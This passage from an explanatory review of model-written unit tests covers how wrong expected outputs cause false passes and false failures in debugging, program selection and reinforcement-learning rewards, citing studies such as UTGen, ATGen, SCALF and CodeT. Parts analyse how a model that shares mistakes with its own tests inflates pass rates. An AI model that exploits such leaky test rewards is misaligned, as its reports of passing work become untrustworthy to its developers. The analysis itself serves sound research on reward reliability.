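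The researchers judged the tests mainly by how well they pick out a correct program among several attempts. On TACO, a set of programming problems, they had 7B models write 16 programs per problem and chose among them with one of the dataset's own tests, either alone or together with the models' tests. Adding the models' tests raised the share of correct choices from 35.83% to 36.70% after training with the first reward only, and from 36.26% to 39.40% after both stages. This suggests that correct but easy tests help little in telling good programs from bad ones.

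Training a 1.5B model only to write tests gave less consistent results. On TACO, the untrained model's tests raised the share of correct programs by 0.2 points and the trained model's by 7.5. On LiveCodeBench, the gains were 7.6 points before training and 7.3 after.

### Learning from the right input with the wrong output

None of these rewards, except the ATGen variant that lost accuracy, gives credit for an input that exposes the bug if its expected output is wrong. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) also gives its test writer no reward unless the expected output matches the reference solution's, and gives a larger reward if other wrong programs fail the test too.

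In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a test with the right input and the wrong expected output is close to being useful, since correcting the output would make it effective. A correct test that misses the bug needs a new input. Their method, SCALF, handles tests with only the output wrong separately. It runs the reference solution on the input, shows the correct output to a copy of the model, and trains the model to write what the copy would write after seeing it. For the remaining tests, SCALF rewards the model for correct outputs and for exposing the bug, and a second model scores the reasoning steps of tests that do both.

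Gan and colleagues tested SCALF against their own versions of UTGen and ATGen, trained on the same problems. The table shows results for two of their three benchmarks, with an untrained 32B model for comparison.

| | CodeContests+: attack rate | Output accuracy | Joint rate | TestCase-Eval: attack rate | Output accuracy | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 33.18% | 55.15% | 23.34% | 18.71% | 40.20% | 9.10% |
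| UTGen 7B | 23.11% | 38.44% | 10.98% | 12.30% | 28.64% | 4.91% |
| ATGen 7B | 38.44% | 82.15% | 25.86% | 22.81% | 63.84% | 9.22% |
| SCALF 7B | 41.19% | 87.41% | 28.83% | 24.48% | 67.08% | 11.37% |

On CodeContests+, SCALF's joint rate is higher than ATGen's by about 13 of 437 tasks, a modest improvement. According to the published rates, SCALF's expected outputs on the same benchmark were right for 70% of the inputs that exposed the bug and for more than 99% of those that did not.

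Difficult inputs may explain part of this gap, but so may the faulty code in the prompt. A model that copied the code's behaviour perfectly would give the correct output for every input except those that expose the bug. High output accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a generator can work out intended behaviour, especially if its attack rate is low.

Multiplying the two rates can also underestimate the joint rate. On MBPP+Fix (Hard), Gan and colleagues' version of UTGen 7B had an attack rate of 24.71% and an output accuracy of 37.06%. The product of these rates is about 9%, but the joint rate was 20.59%. In Prasad and colleagues' experiment, the rates were 41.96% and 58.04%, with a product of about 24%, and the joint rate was 20.20%. The two joint rates are close even though the other rates differ widely. One likely reason for the underestimate is that a malformed test or an invalid input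 fails on both counts, so the two kinds of success occur together more often than if they were independent.

### When a trusted program supplies the outputs

Some evaluations avoid the trade-off by asking the model only for a test input. One is TestCase-Eval, which Yang, Kuang and colleagues introduced in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025). It contains 500 Codeforces problems from 2024 and 100,000 incorrect programs that people had submitted. The researchers left out problems with several valid answers and checked that ten correct programs returned identical outputs.

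The benchmark has two tasks. In *fault coverage*, the model gets only the problem and writes *N* inputs, and the score is the share of incorrect programs that at least one input exposes. In *fault exposure*, the model also gets one incorrect program and writes a single input to break it. The score, called the attack rate, is the share of programs the model breaks.

| | Fault coverage, 1 input | Fault coverage, 20 inputs | Fault exposure |
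|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 56.2% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8% | 95.7% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.3% | 80.0% | 36.5% |

With 20 inputs, Qwen3-32B almost matched two expert competitive programmers, who worked on 20 of the problems. It did much worse when it had only one input to make a particular program fail. It exposed the fault in 52.7% of programs that failed an early Codeforces test and 33.2% of those that failed only late ones. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

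These scores measure only the quality of the inputs. A model that wrote `[7,1,4,10,3,8]` as an input for `median` would get full credit even if it went on to give the expected output as 6 instead of 5.5. *Nexus* (2025) suggests that models are worse at writing expected outputs than inputs. When GPT-4.1-nano wrote whole tests for seven benchmarks, at least 80% of the wrong tests on nearly every benchmark had a wrong expected output, and the rest had an invalid or flawed input.

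In Gan and colleagues' figures for TestCase-Eval, Qwen3-32B had an attack rate of 18.71% when it had to supply the output too, and only 9.10% of its tests were effective. Yang and colleagues reported an attack rate of 43.8% for the same model, but the two rates are not directly comparable, because Gan and colleagues used 3,341 tasks with shorter prompts and may have run the model with different settings. A model may also choose simpler inputs when it has to work out the answers.

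The format of Codeforces problems strengthens the trade-off. In 439 of the 500 problems, a single input holds several separate cases, and Yang and colleagues encouraged the models to include varied ones. Suppose each case has a 10% chance of exposing the bug and the model gets each answer right 95% of the time. If the cases are independent, an input with ten of them exposes the bug 65% of the time, but all ten answers are right only 60% of the time. Adding cases doesn't carry this risk of wrong answers when a trusted program supplies the outputs.

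The attack rate also depends on which wrong programs the benchmark contains. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, found that most wrong submissions repeat a few obvious errors, which inflates the scores of weak tests. They kept 9,347 programs with distinct patterns of failure, less than 2% of the original submissions. Tests from the best combination of model and method they tried rejected only about 60% of these programs.

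Systems that build tests for training, such as Klear-CodeTest, often take outputs from programs for the same reason. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), a model writes only a program that generates inputs, and the system keeps a set of tests only if at least two verified human solutions agree on every output. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) measures the errors that such a system avoids. Among inputs for which all the accepted programs gave the same output, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote that output as the expected one for 44% on one set of problems and 28% on another. For the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 59% and 50%, which the paper describes as too low to use as a reward.

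## How a wrong test becomes a false pass or a false failure

When test results serve as a reward, a program earns the reward by returning the tests' expected outputs, whether or not those outputs are right. The damage from a wrong test therefore depends on both the program and the test.

### Four tests and four programs

If each of the four `median` tests were used alone as the reward, a program would earn 1 for passing and 0 for failing. The table shows the rewards for the corrected program, the buggy program, and two programs that are wrong in other ways. One returns the lower of the two middle values for even-length lists, and the other averages the two values but rounds up to a whole number.

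| Test | Corrected | Buggy (upper middle) | Lower middle | Rounds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: `median([3,1,2]) == 2` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effective: `median([1,2,3,4]) == 2.5` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misguided: `median([1,2,3,4]) == 3` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fail-both: `median([7,1,4,10,3,8]) == 6` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The misguided test gives the buggy program a false pass and the correct program a false failure. The fail-both test also fails the correct program, but it rightly fails the buggy one. It gives a false pass only to the program that rounds up, which makes the same mistake that produced the 6. The neutral test has no oracle error but still gives three false passes, because its input doesn't expose any of the bugs.

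When Zhao and colleagues gave models buggy code, the models wrote about four fail-both tests for every misguided one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and concludes that tests written by models mostly err by rejecting correct code. In one audit it cites, a model wrote extra tests to repair weak suites, and 61.9% of those tests wrongly rejected the reference solution.

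Many training methods use rewards only to compare programs written for the same task. In *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the model writes a group of programs, and program *i* with reward *r*ᵢ gets the advantage

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

The mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

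Suppose a group contains four correct programs and four copies of the buggy one. If the effective test is the only reward, the correct programs get an advantage of about +1 and the buggy ones about −1. The misguided test swaps the signs, so training makes the model more likely to write the bug. With the neutral or the fail-both test, all eight programs get the same reward, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task.

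### Three ways to turn test results into a reward

Under the usual strict rule, a program must pass every test to earn a reward. One alternative makes the reward equal to the share of tests the program passes. Another ranks several candidate programs by the number of tests they pass and keeps the best. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* ranks the candidates on a pool of the tests that the model wrote for all of them.

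Suppose one test in a suite of five is wrong. In the first two rows of the table, three of the other tests are neutral and one is effective. In the last row, all four others are neutral.

| The wrong test | Correct program passes | Buggy program passes | All tests must pass | Share of tests passed | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-both | 4 | 3 | Neither is rewarded | 0.8 against 0.6 | Correct program first |
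| Misguided | 4 | 4 | Neither is rewarded | 0.8 against 0.8 | Tie |
| Misguided, no effective test | 4 | 5 | Only the buggy program is rewarded | 0.8 against 1.0 | Buggy program first |

Under the strict rule, a single wrong test of either kind rejects every correct program. The other two rules depend on the difference between the two programs' scores. Neutral and fail-both tests affect both programs equally, so the difference is the number of effective tests minus the number of misguided ones, the same *E* − *M* that removed the neutral tests from Huang and colleagues' figures.

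The strict rule works better when every program in a group is wrong. If the best of them passes four tests out of five, the share rule gives it a positive advantage, and training makes the model more likely to write it. The rank rule also favors one of the wrong programs. Under the strict rule, all the programs earn 0, so the group doesn't change the model.

### One wrong test in five

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when counting passed tests favours a correct program over a wrong one. They trained one model to write both programs and tests. Their analysis assumes that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong test. Let *p*ᵤ be the share of tests that are correct, *p*₀₁ the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and *p*₀₀ the chance that it passes a wrong test. The expected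 difference between the two programs on one test is

μ = *p*ᵤ(1 − *p*₀₁) − (1 − *p*ᵤ)*p*₀₀

The first term is the rate of effective tests and the second is the rate of misguided ones. If μ is positive, the correct program will almost certainly pass more tests than the incorrect one, given enough independent tests. If μ is zero or negative, adding tests doesn't guarantee this.

In an ablation with a 14-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues measured *p*₀₁ at 36.5% and *p*₀₀ at 9.1%. If one test in five is wrong, *p*ᵤ is 0.8 and μ is about 0.49. The rest of this calculation uses their two rates and assumes five independent tests, each with a 20% chance of being wrong.

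A correct program passes all five tests with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A wrong program passes a given test with probability 0.8 × 0.365 + 0.2 × 0.091, or about 31%, and all five with probability 0.3%. The strict rule therefore passes almost no wrong programs but rejects two-thirds of the correct ones. Under the share rule, a correct program scores 0.80 on average and a wrong one 0.31. Under the rank rule, the correct program ranks above the wrong one about 95% of the time and ties in most of the other cases.

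The difference grows with the size of the suite. With 20 tests, a correct program passes them all only about 1% of the time, while the rank rule becomes more reliable. Adding tests also makes false passes rarer under the strict rule, but the rate is already 0.3%, so it can't fall much further.

The wrong program has a 31% chance of passing a test. Correct tests that miss the bug account for 29 points of this, and wrong tests that happen to expect the program's output account for the other 2. To reduce false passes here, a reward designer would gain more from better test inputs than from more accurate expected outputs.

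*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* derives a similar condition with a formula for the risk. Let α be the rate of wrong tests and δ the rate of effective tests for whichever wrong candidate they expose least often. With *N* candidates, at least one of them correct, and *K* independent tests, the chance of choosing a wrong program is at most

(*N* − 1) · exp(−*K*(δ − α)² / 2)

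provided that δ is greater than α. With 16 candidates, δ = 0.5 and α = 0.2, it takes 127 tests to bring this limit down to 5%. The experiments on the TACO problems used 16 generated tests for 16 candidates, and for that number the formula gives a limit above 1, which guarantees nothing.

The condition is also stricter than necessary because α counts every wrong test against the correct program. A wrong candidate usually fails the fail-both tests too, so those tests don't change its rank relative to the correct program. Wang and colleagues' μ subtracts only the misguided tests.

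### Why whole suites are right more often than expected

If each test is correct with probability *p* and errors are independent, all *n* tests in a suite are correct with probability *pⁿ*. Under the strict rule, which rewards a program only if it passes every test, this is also the probability that a correct program earns the reward.

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2024 to write ten tests for each problem and reported both kinds of accuracy in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*. The table compares their suite-level results on HumanEval with the values the formula gives.

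| Model | Correct outputs | Suites predicted by *p*¹⁰ | Suites measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.77% | 34% | 59.15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.14% | 32% | 56.71% |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.69% | 19% | 49.39% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 84.85% | 19% | 44.50% |

The measured figures are 25 to 30 points above the predictions. On MBPP the gap is wider, with 21% predicted for GPT-4o and 58.73% measured. This is probably because wrong tests cluster in certain tasks. Suppose a model writes ten tests per task, gets every test right on 60% of tasks, and has a 75% chance of getting each test right on the other 40%. Its test-level accuracy is 90%, but its suite-level accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75¹⁰, or about 62%.

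The same holds for any uneven spread of errors. If *p*ₜ is the accuracy on task *t*, the expected share of correct suites is the average of *p*ₜⁿ. That average equals the overall accuracy raised to the power *n* if accuracy is the same on every task, and is higher otherwise.

Wrong tests are probably concentrated in the hard tasks. Before Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B, 72.8% of its tests were correct on MBPP but only 20.7% on Codeforces problems. Gupta and Joshi found a related pattern, in which a model that judged answers without a reference solution rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

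Under the strict rule, more tasks have a usable reward than *pⁿ* suggests because errors cluster. In the remaining tasks, however, every correct program fails, and correct programs for hard tasks are the most useful for training.

### How likely a passing program is to be correct

Someone who uses a test-based reward sees only whether a program passed. Suppose 50 of 100 programs are correct and all 50 pass. If a fifth of the wrong programs pass too, 60 programs pass, and 50 of them (83%) are correct. If wrong tests also reject half of the correct programs, 35 programs pass, and 25 of them (71%) are correct.

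In general, let *c* be the share of programs that are correct, *s* the chance that a correct program passes and *f* the chance that a wrong one does. The correct programs that pass make up *cs* of the total and the wrong ones (1 − *c*)*f*, so the share of passing programs that are correct is

*cs* / (*cs* + (1 − *c*)*f*)

| *c* | *s* | *f* | Passing programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 83% |
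| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 29% |

The third row uses the same tests as the first on a harder task, where only a tenth of the programs are correct. Most of the programs that pass are now wrong. In the fourth row, *f* equals *s*, so a program that passes is as likely to be correct as one chosen at random. In the last row, *f* is greater than *s*, so a program that passes is less likely to be correct than one chosen at random.

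A failure can also be misleading. GPT-4o's first programs for HumanEval were right 92.1% of the time, and about 59% of its test suites were fully correct. If errors in programs and suites were unrelated, about 38% of all programs would be correct but rejected by a wrong test, while only about 8% would be wrong. More than four-fifths of the failures would then be false. The real share is probably lower, because programs and suites tend to go wrong on the same hard tasks, but Chen and colleagues found that false failures outnumbered true ones on HumanEval and MBPP. They attribute the better results on LiveCodeBench to its harder problems, where the models' own programs were wrong more often.

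### When the reward points the wrong way

The share of correct programs among those that pass depends on the ratio of *s* to *f*, but learning from a group of programs depends on the difference. A correct program receives an average reward of *s*, and a wrong one receives *f*. Subtracting the group's mean reward removes what the two have in common and leaves the gap *s* − *f*, which statisticians call *Youden's index*, or *J*.

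Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for a simplified version of GRPO. Let *w* be the probability that the model writes a wrong program for a given task. Over the course of training, it changes at the rate

d*w*/d*t* = −η · (*J*/σ) · *w*²(1 − *w*)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every other factor is positive, so the sign of *J* determines the direction of change. Wrong programs become rarer if *J* is above zero and take over if it is below zero. If *J* is zero, nothing changes on average. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with *J* = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with perfect rewards. They saw the predicted change at zero when they trained a model on Python tasks with artificially corrupted rewards.

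The equation describes one task, and an average over many tasks can hide one where *J* is negative. Suppose nine tasks have perfect suites, with *J* = 1. The tenth task's suite has only neutral and misguided tests, so it passes the buggy program and fails the correct one, and its *J* is −1. The average is 0.8, but the model still learns the bug on the tenth task.

More training wouldn't fix this, because the same test gives the same wrong verdict every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) points out that errors that vary randomly between attempts average out, whereas a suite that accepts a particular wrong program rewards it each time it appears. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that neither the overall error rate nor *J* predicts training well when the errors follow a pattern.

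### When the program and its tests share a mistake

A wrong test gives a false pass only if the program returns the same wrong output that the test expects. This rarely happens by chance when the answers are numbers or long strings, but a model that writes both the program and the test may make the same mistake in each.

Suppose a model misreads a specification 20% of the time when writing a program and 20% of the time when writing the tests, always in the same way. Suppose also that it makes no other mistakes and its tests catch every misread program unless they share the misreading. The table shows what happens as the two misreadings coincide more often.

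| Misread programs whose tests share the misreading | Correct programs that pass (*s*) | Wrong programs that pass (*f*) | All programs that pass | Passing programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 80% | 20% | 68% | 94% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 50% | 80% | 87.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

In the last row, every program passes, so there are no false failures, but the tests can't show which programs are wrong. When the tests and programs share mistakes, false failures become false passes. A developer who watches only the pass rate would see an improvement, even though the tests have become less useful.

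The effect on ranking is just as large. Rearranged, Wang and colleagues' condition requires that

*p*ᵤ > *p*₀₀ / (1 − *p*₀₁ + *p*₀₀)

If *p*₀₀, the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test, is the measured 9.1%, choosing the program that passes the most tests works as long as more than 13% of the tests are correct. When the program and the tests share a misreading of the task, *p*₀₀ might be 90%, and more than 59% of the tests would have to be correct.

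Direct measurements of shared errors are scarce. Wang and colleagues' *p*₀₀ comes closest, because one model wrote both the programs and the tests. It was 9.1% with their reward and 14.7% with a simpler one based only on whether correct programs pass the tests. They did not measure the rate for tests written by a different model, so it's unclear how much of it comes from shared mistakes. Some wrong programs would pass wrong tests by chance, especially when a program can return only true or false. If a test wrongly expects 51 to be prime, any program that gets 51 wrong will pass it.

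Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that used a model's most common answer to each mathematics problem as the answer key. At the start of training, only 37% of the keys were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because a wrong answer seldom matched a wrong key. For a function that returns a number, a wrong expected output should likewise seldom match the output of wrong code, unless the model tends to repeat the same mistake.

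Programs that agents write separately from one specification can also fail on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program and tended to fail on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. They kept the 48 programs that passed 200 initial tests and ran them on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

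Programs written by different agents and in different programming languages shared failures, many of which Ron and colleagues traced to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Using a different company's model to write the tests may therefore not remove the shared mistakes. Taking a majority vote among three programs lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But if each program had failed independently at the average rate, a majority would have failed on fewer than one input in a million.

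These figures count programs that fail on the same input, even if their wrong outputs differ. Each output had 241 parts, so two programs could fail on one input in different ways. A false pass requires the test's expected output to match the program's wrong output exactly, so the overlap between programs probably overstates how often false passes occur.

The order of writing also matters, because a model that sees the program before writing tests can copy the program's mistakes as well as repeat its own. If only effective tests rejected a wrong program, *f* would be about 75% for tests written from the description and 86% for tests written with the code in view, based on the detection rates for hard-to-find bugs in *On the risk of coding before testing*. Fail-both tests would lower these values under the strict rule.

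*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) notes that earlier research measured whether generated programs are correct and how much they differ, but not whether they fail independently. Apparently nobody has yet made the comparison that matters most for rewards, which is how often a wrong program passes wrong tests from the model that wrote it versus a different model.

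## What wrong tests do to debugging, selection and training

Tests written by a model can determine whether a program is revised, which of several programs is kept, or which programs are rewarded in training. The damage from a wrong expected output is easiest to see in debugging, because researchers can compare each program before and after revision.

### Debugging with a model's own tests

Chen and colleagues had each of their four models debug its own programs with the ten tests it had written for each problem. The model revised a program until it passed all ten tests, for up to two rounds. The problems came from HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench, which sorts its problems by difficulty.

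A program counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's own tests. The table covers GPT-4o's first programs, and the last column is calculated from the others.

| Problems | Correct, passed | Correct, failed | Wrong, failed | Wrong, passed | Failures that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.3% | 33.5% | 9.8% | 2.4% | 77% |
| MBPP | 52.4% | 24.9% | 15.3% | 7.4% | 62% |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 32.7% | 56.6% | 8.8% | 1.9% | 87% |
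| LiveCodeBench, medium | 5.1% | 28.0% | 64.6% | 2.3% | 30% |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 0.0% | 6.0% | 91.4% | 2.6% | 6% |

False failures far outnumbered false passes on every set. On easy problems, most programs that failed were correct, while on medium and hard problems most were wrong. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite pattern for medium and hard problems, but its figures are clear.)

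These shares largely determine whether revision can help. Let *a* be the chance that a revision repairs a wrong program and *b* the chance that it breaks a correct one. Since the model revises only programs that fail, the share of correct programs changes by

(wrong, failed) · *a* − (correct, failed) · *b*

For GPT-4o on HumanEval, the net gain from revision is 9.8*a* − 33.5*b*, where *a* is the chance that the model repairs a wrong program and *b* is the chance that it breaks a correct one. Revision therefore helps only if *a* is at least 3.4 times *b*. That ratio must be at least 6.4 on easy LiveCodeBench problems, but only 0.43 on medium ones.

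Chen and colleagues gave the model either a *label*, which stated only that its program was incorrect, or *details*, which also included the failed test's input, the expected output and the program's actual output. The table shows the share of correct programs before revision and after two rounds.

| Model | HumanEval+: first program | Label | Details | LiveCodeBench: first program | Label | Details |
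|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 86.6% | 85.4% | 46.0% | 49.1% | 48.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 86.6% | 79.3% | 55.8% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 69.5% | 67.1% | 30.2% | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 35.8% | 34.7% | 32.0% |

Every model ended up with fewer correct programs on HumanEval+ than it started with. With detailed feedback, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 16 fewer correct programs out of 164. On LiveCodeBench, only GPT-4o improved, and most of its gain came from medium problems, where the label was usually right.

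After two rounds, details never gave a better overall result than a label, although they contain more information. This is probably because a false label indicates only that something is wrong, so the model can reread the description and write the same program again, while a wrong expected output also shows it what to change. In one HumanEval problem, the function must return the largest index whose element is smaller than the one before it. GPT-4o wrote a correct function, which returned 4 for [5,4,3,2,1], but its own test expected 1. After seeing both values, it reinterpreted the condition to match the test and wrote a wrong program.

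Writing more tests did not help. When GPT-4o wrote 20 tests per HumanEval problem instead of 10, the share of fully correct suites fell from 59.15% to 48.17%, and debugging with details solved one fewer problem.

Chen and colleagues instead left out the expected output. They ran the program on a test's input, recorded its variables after each block of code, and asked the model whether each step fitted the description. Inputs are the more reliable half of a test. On HumanEval, 97.6% of GPT-4o's inputs were valid and 89.8% of its expected outputs were right. After two rounds, HumanEval+ scores had risen by 0.6 points, or one problem, for each of three models and fallen by 1.8 points for Claude. On LiveCodeBench, scores rose by 0.5 to 1.6 points. The method mostly avoided damaging programs rather than repairing them, and on LiveCodeBench a bare pass/fail label still helped GPT-4o more.

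### Guards against wrong expected outputs

Prasad and colleagues kept the expected outputs but tried to limit the harm from wrong ones. Their debugging method, UTDebug, has the model work out the output for each test input eight times. It keeps the most common answer if that answer gets more than half of the votes, and otherwise discards the test. In each debugging round, UTDebug generates several tests and shows the model one that the program failed. It accepts the model's revision only if the revised program passes a larger share of the whole set, and otherwise restores the previous version.

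The four `median` tests show how the two guards depend on each other. The buggy and corrected programs each pass two of the tests, so repairing the bug doesn't raise the share of tests passed, and UTDebug undoes the repair. UTDebug would accept a revision that rounds every average up, because that program passes three tests.

Voting could prevent this. The 6 in `median([7,1,4,10,3,8]) == 6` comes from a slip, and most of the eight attempts would probably give 5.5. With that test corrected, the repaired program passes three tests and the buggy one still passes two, so the repair is kept. Voting would help less with the misguided test if the model saw the buggy code and copied its behaviour in every attempt.

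Discarding tests without a majority probably also removes some useful ones. A model is more likely to give inconsistent answers for inputs whose outputs are hard to work out, and those are often the inputs that expose bugs.

Prasad and colleagues tested the method on their three sets of faulty programs. On the hard set, Qwen2.5 7B's share of correct programs was 12.9 percentage points higher with tests from the trained UTGen model than when it explained its own bugs without tests, and 5.3 points higher than with tests from an untrained model. Qwen2.5 32B gained more than 12.35 points on the hard set over other ways of generating tests with a model, but only about 3 points on HE+Fix, where almost any input exposes the bug.

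Those comparisons feed tests from different sources into the same debugging method, so they measure the value of better tests, not of the guards. Every program in the three sets was also faulty at the start. In terms of the formula above, the experiments therefore measure mainly how often revision repairs a wrong program. Most of the harm in Chen and colleagues' study came from revising correct programs. A developer who runs UTDebug on all of a model's programs would encounter both kinds.

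### Choosing among several programs

When generated tests are used only to choose between finished programs, a wrong expected output can't make any program worse, but it can lead to the wrong choice. *CodeT* (2022), which predates the debugging methods, had a model write many programs and many tests for each problem, and grouped the programs that passed exactly the same tests. It scored each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they passed, then returned a program from the highest-scoring group. With a version of OpenAI's early code model Codex, this raised the share of HumanEval problems solved from 47.0% to 65.8%.

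Multiplying the number of programs that agree by the number of tests they pass protects against random errors, because few programs will agree on the same wrong output, but it does not protect against a common misreading. Suppose 30 programs return the correct median and pass nine tests out of ten, while 70 share the upper-middle bug and pass five. The correct group scores 270 and the buggy one 350, so the method returns a buggy program even though the correct ones pass more tests.

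Prasad and colleagues picked the program that passed the largest share of generated tests from ten candidates. On HumanEval+, with programs written by Qwen2.5 7B, using UTGen's tests led to a correct pick 4.43 percentage points more often than using an 8-billion-parameter *reward model*, which scores a program without running it.

Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison for ATGen, the test generator they trained against increasingly hard bugs. For each problem from APPS, they sampled several programs and kept the one that passed the most out of ten generated tests. The chosen program was correct for 35.00% of problems with ATGen's tests and 30.67% with UTGen's. The paper's upper bound, labeled "Human Expert", was 38.33%. The percentages appear to be out of 300 problems, which would make the difference between the two generators 13 problems.

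The narrow gap to the upper bound is weak evidence of how often the tests were wrong. If the upper bound is right, most of these problems had no correct candidate, so no set of tests could have selected a correct program for them. A wrong test that all the candidates fail also does not affect selection.

Li and colleagues found that results for the ATGen models hardly changed with more than ten tests. They attribute this to training, which rewards the generator for finding a single input that exposes the bug. Another possible reason is that the extra tests repeat the same inputs or the same errors, since under the formulas in the last section, more tests make selection more reliable only if the tests are independent.

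### Generated tests as the only reward

Li and colleagues also used the generated tests to train a program-writing model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with reinforcement learning. They compared rewards based on tests from ATGen, UTGen, and an untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prompted to write tests. The model trained on ATGen's tests wrote more correct programs on both APPS and Codeforces than the models trained on the other two generators' tests.

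The training curves suggest why. The total reward was the average of three scores, two for the format of the answer and one for the share of tests passed. With tests from the untrained generator, the total levelled off at about 0.7, by which time the model was earning full marks for format. The test score must therefore have been about 0.7 × 3 − 2 = 0.1, so the programs passed only about a tenth of the tests.

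Li and colleagues say that these tests weren't effective enough to provide a useful signal. Wrong expected outputs are a more natural explanation for the low pass rate, because the programs would have passed most of them if the tests had merely been too easy. In the earlier evaluation, only 26.56% of this generator's expected outputs were right. If the same rate held during training, a perfect program would have passed about a quarter of the tests, and the average reward could not have risen above about 0.76. ATGen's expected outputs were right 74.42% of the time, which puts its limit at about 0.91. The small model's own mistakes must also have lowered the pass rate.

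In the comparison, a generator whose tests had more accurate outputs and exposed more bugs gave a better reward than two less accurate ones. This doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that tests from a good generator can stand in for human-written ones, since none of the three runs used human-written tests as the reward.

### Adding generated tests to an existing suite

Many training datasets already have tests, which generated tests may or may not improve. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* started from a collection of 12,275 competitive programming problems with human solutions labelled correct or incorrect. In a sample of 257 problems, the original tests for 81 accepted more than 5% of the incorrect solutions.

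For each problem, a model wrote ten input generators, and the researchers drew 15 candidate tests from each. They kept only tests on which human solutions agreed, so a remaining test could have a wrong expected output only if the solutions shared a mistake or the problem didn't allow the input.

The added tests cut the share of wrong programs that the suites accepted from 8.27% to 2.11%, but they had a drawback that varied greatly between problems.

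| | Wrong programs accepted: before | After | Correct programs accepted: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One problem | 32.91% | 0% | 100% | 98.28% |
| Another problem | 5.26% | 0% | 100% | 11.76% |

In both problems, every program that passes the enlarged suite is correct. But learning depends on the gap between the acceptance rates of correct and wrong programs (*J* in the last section). This gap rose from 0.67 to 0.98 in the first problem and fell from 0.95 to 0.12 in the second, where the new tests rejected almost nine-tenths of the correct programs. Overall, the added tests lowered acceptance of wrong programs by about 6 points, so they improved the average gap only if they rejected fewer than about 6% of the correct programs.

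It's hard to say what went wrong in a problem like the second one. According to the paper, a new failure can mean that the test is invalid, that a solution labelled correct is wrong, or that the problem is unsuitable, for example because it allows several answers. The researchers therefore removed suspect tests, solutions and whole problems. Of the 3,928 problems with checked solutions, 3,061 remained after this step, and 2,723 made it into the final collection.

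They then trained Qwen2.5 7B for 10,000 steps with rewards for correctness, once with the original tests and once with the added correctness tests and further large inputs meant to measure speed. On held-out problems from the same collection, 43.5% of programs were correct after training with the original tests and 46.9% after training with the added ones.

Results on LiveCodeBench don't show the same gain. With a limit of ten seconds per test, the model trained on the original tests got 44.2% right, compared with 42.6% when only the correctness tests were added and 42.1% when both kinds were. A gap of 2 points between single training runs could be noise, but there's no sign that the stricter suite made the model better at programming in general. The evaluation on the first collection also used generated tests, so part of the 3.4-point gain may come from learning to pass tests of that kind.

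### Rewards that tolerate a faulty test

Filtering removes some wrong tests, and a reward can also be designed to account for the rest. Zhang, Yan and colleagues took this approach in August 2026 with a *dense* reward, which gives graded credit instead of all or nothing.

The example below illustrates the logic with a simple rule instead of their reward. The rule rewards any program that passes at least a certain number of tests, and the example uses the same five tests and pass rates as the calculation in the previous section. The last column instead assumes that the programs and tests share a misreading, so wrong programs pass 90% of the wrong tests.

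| Tests a program must pass | Correct programs rewarded | Wrong programs rewarded | Wrong programs rewarded, shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
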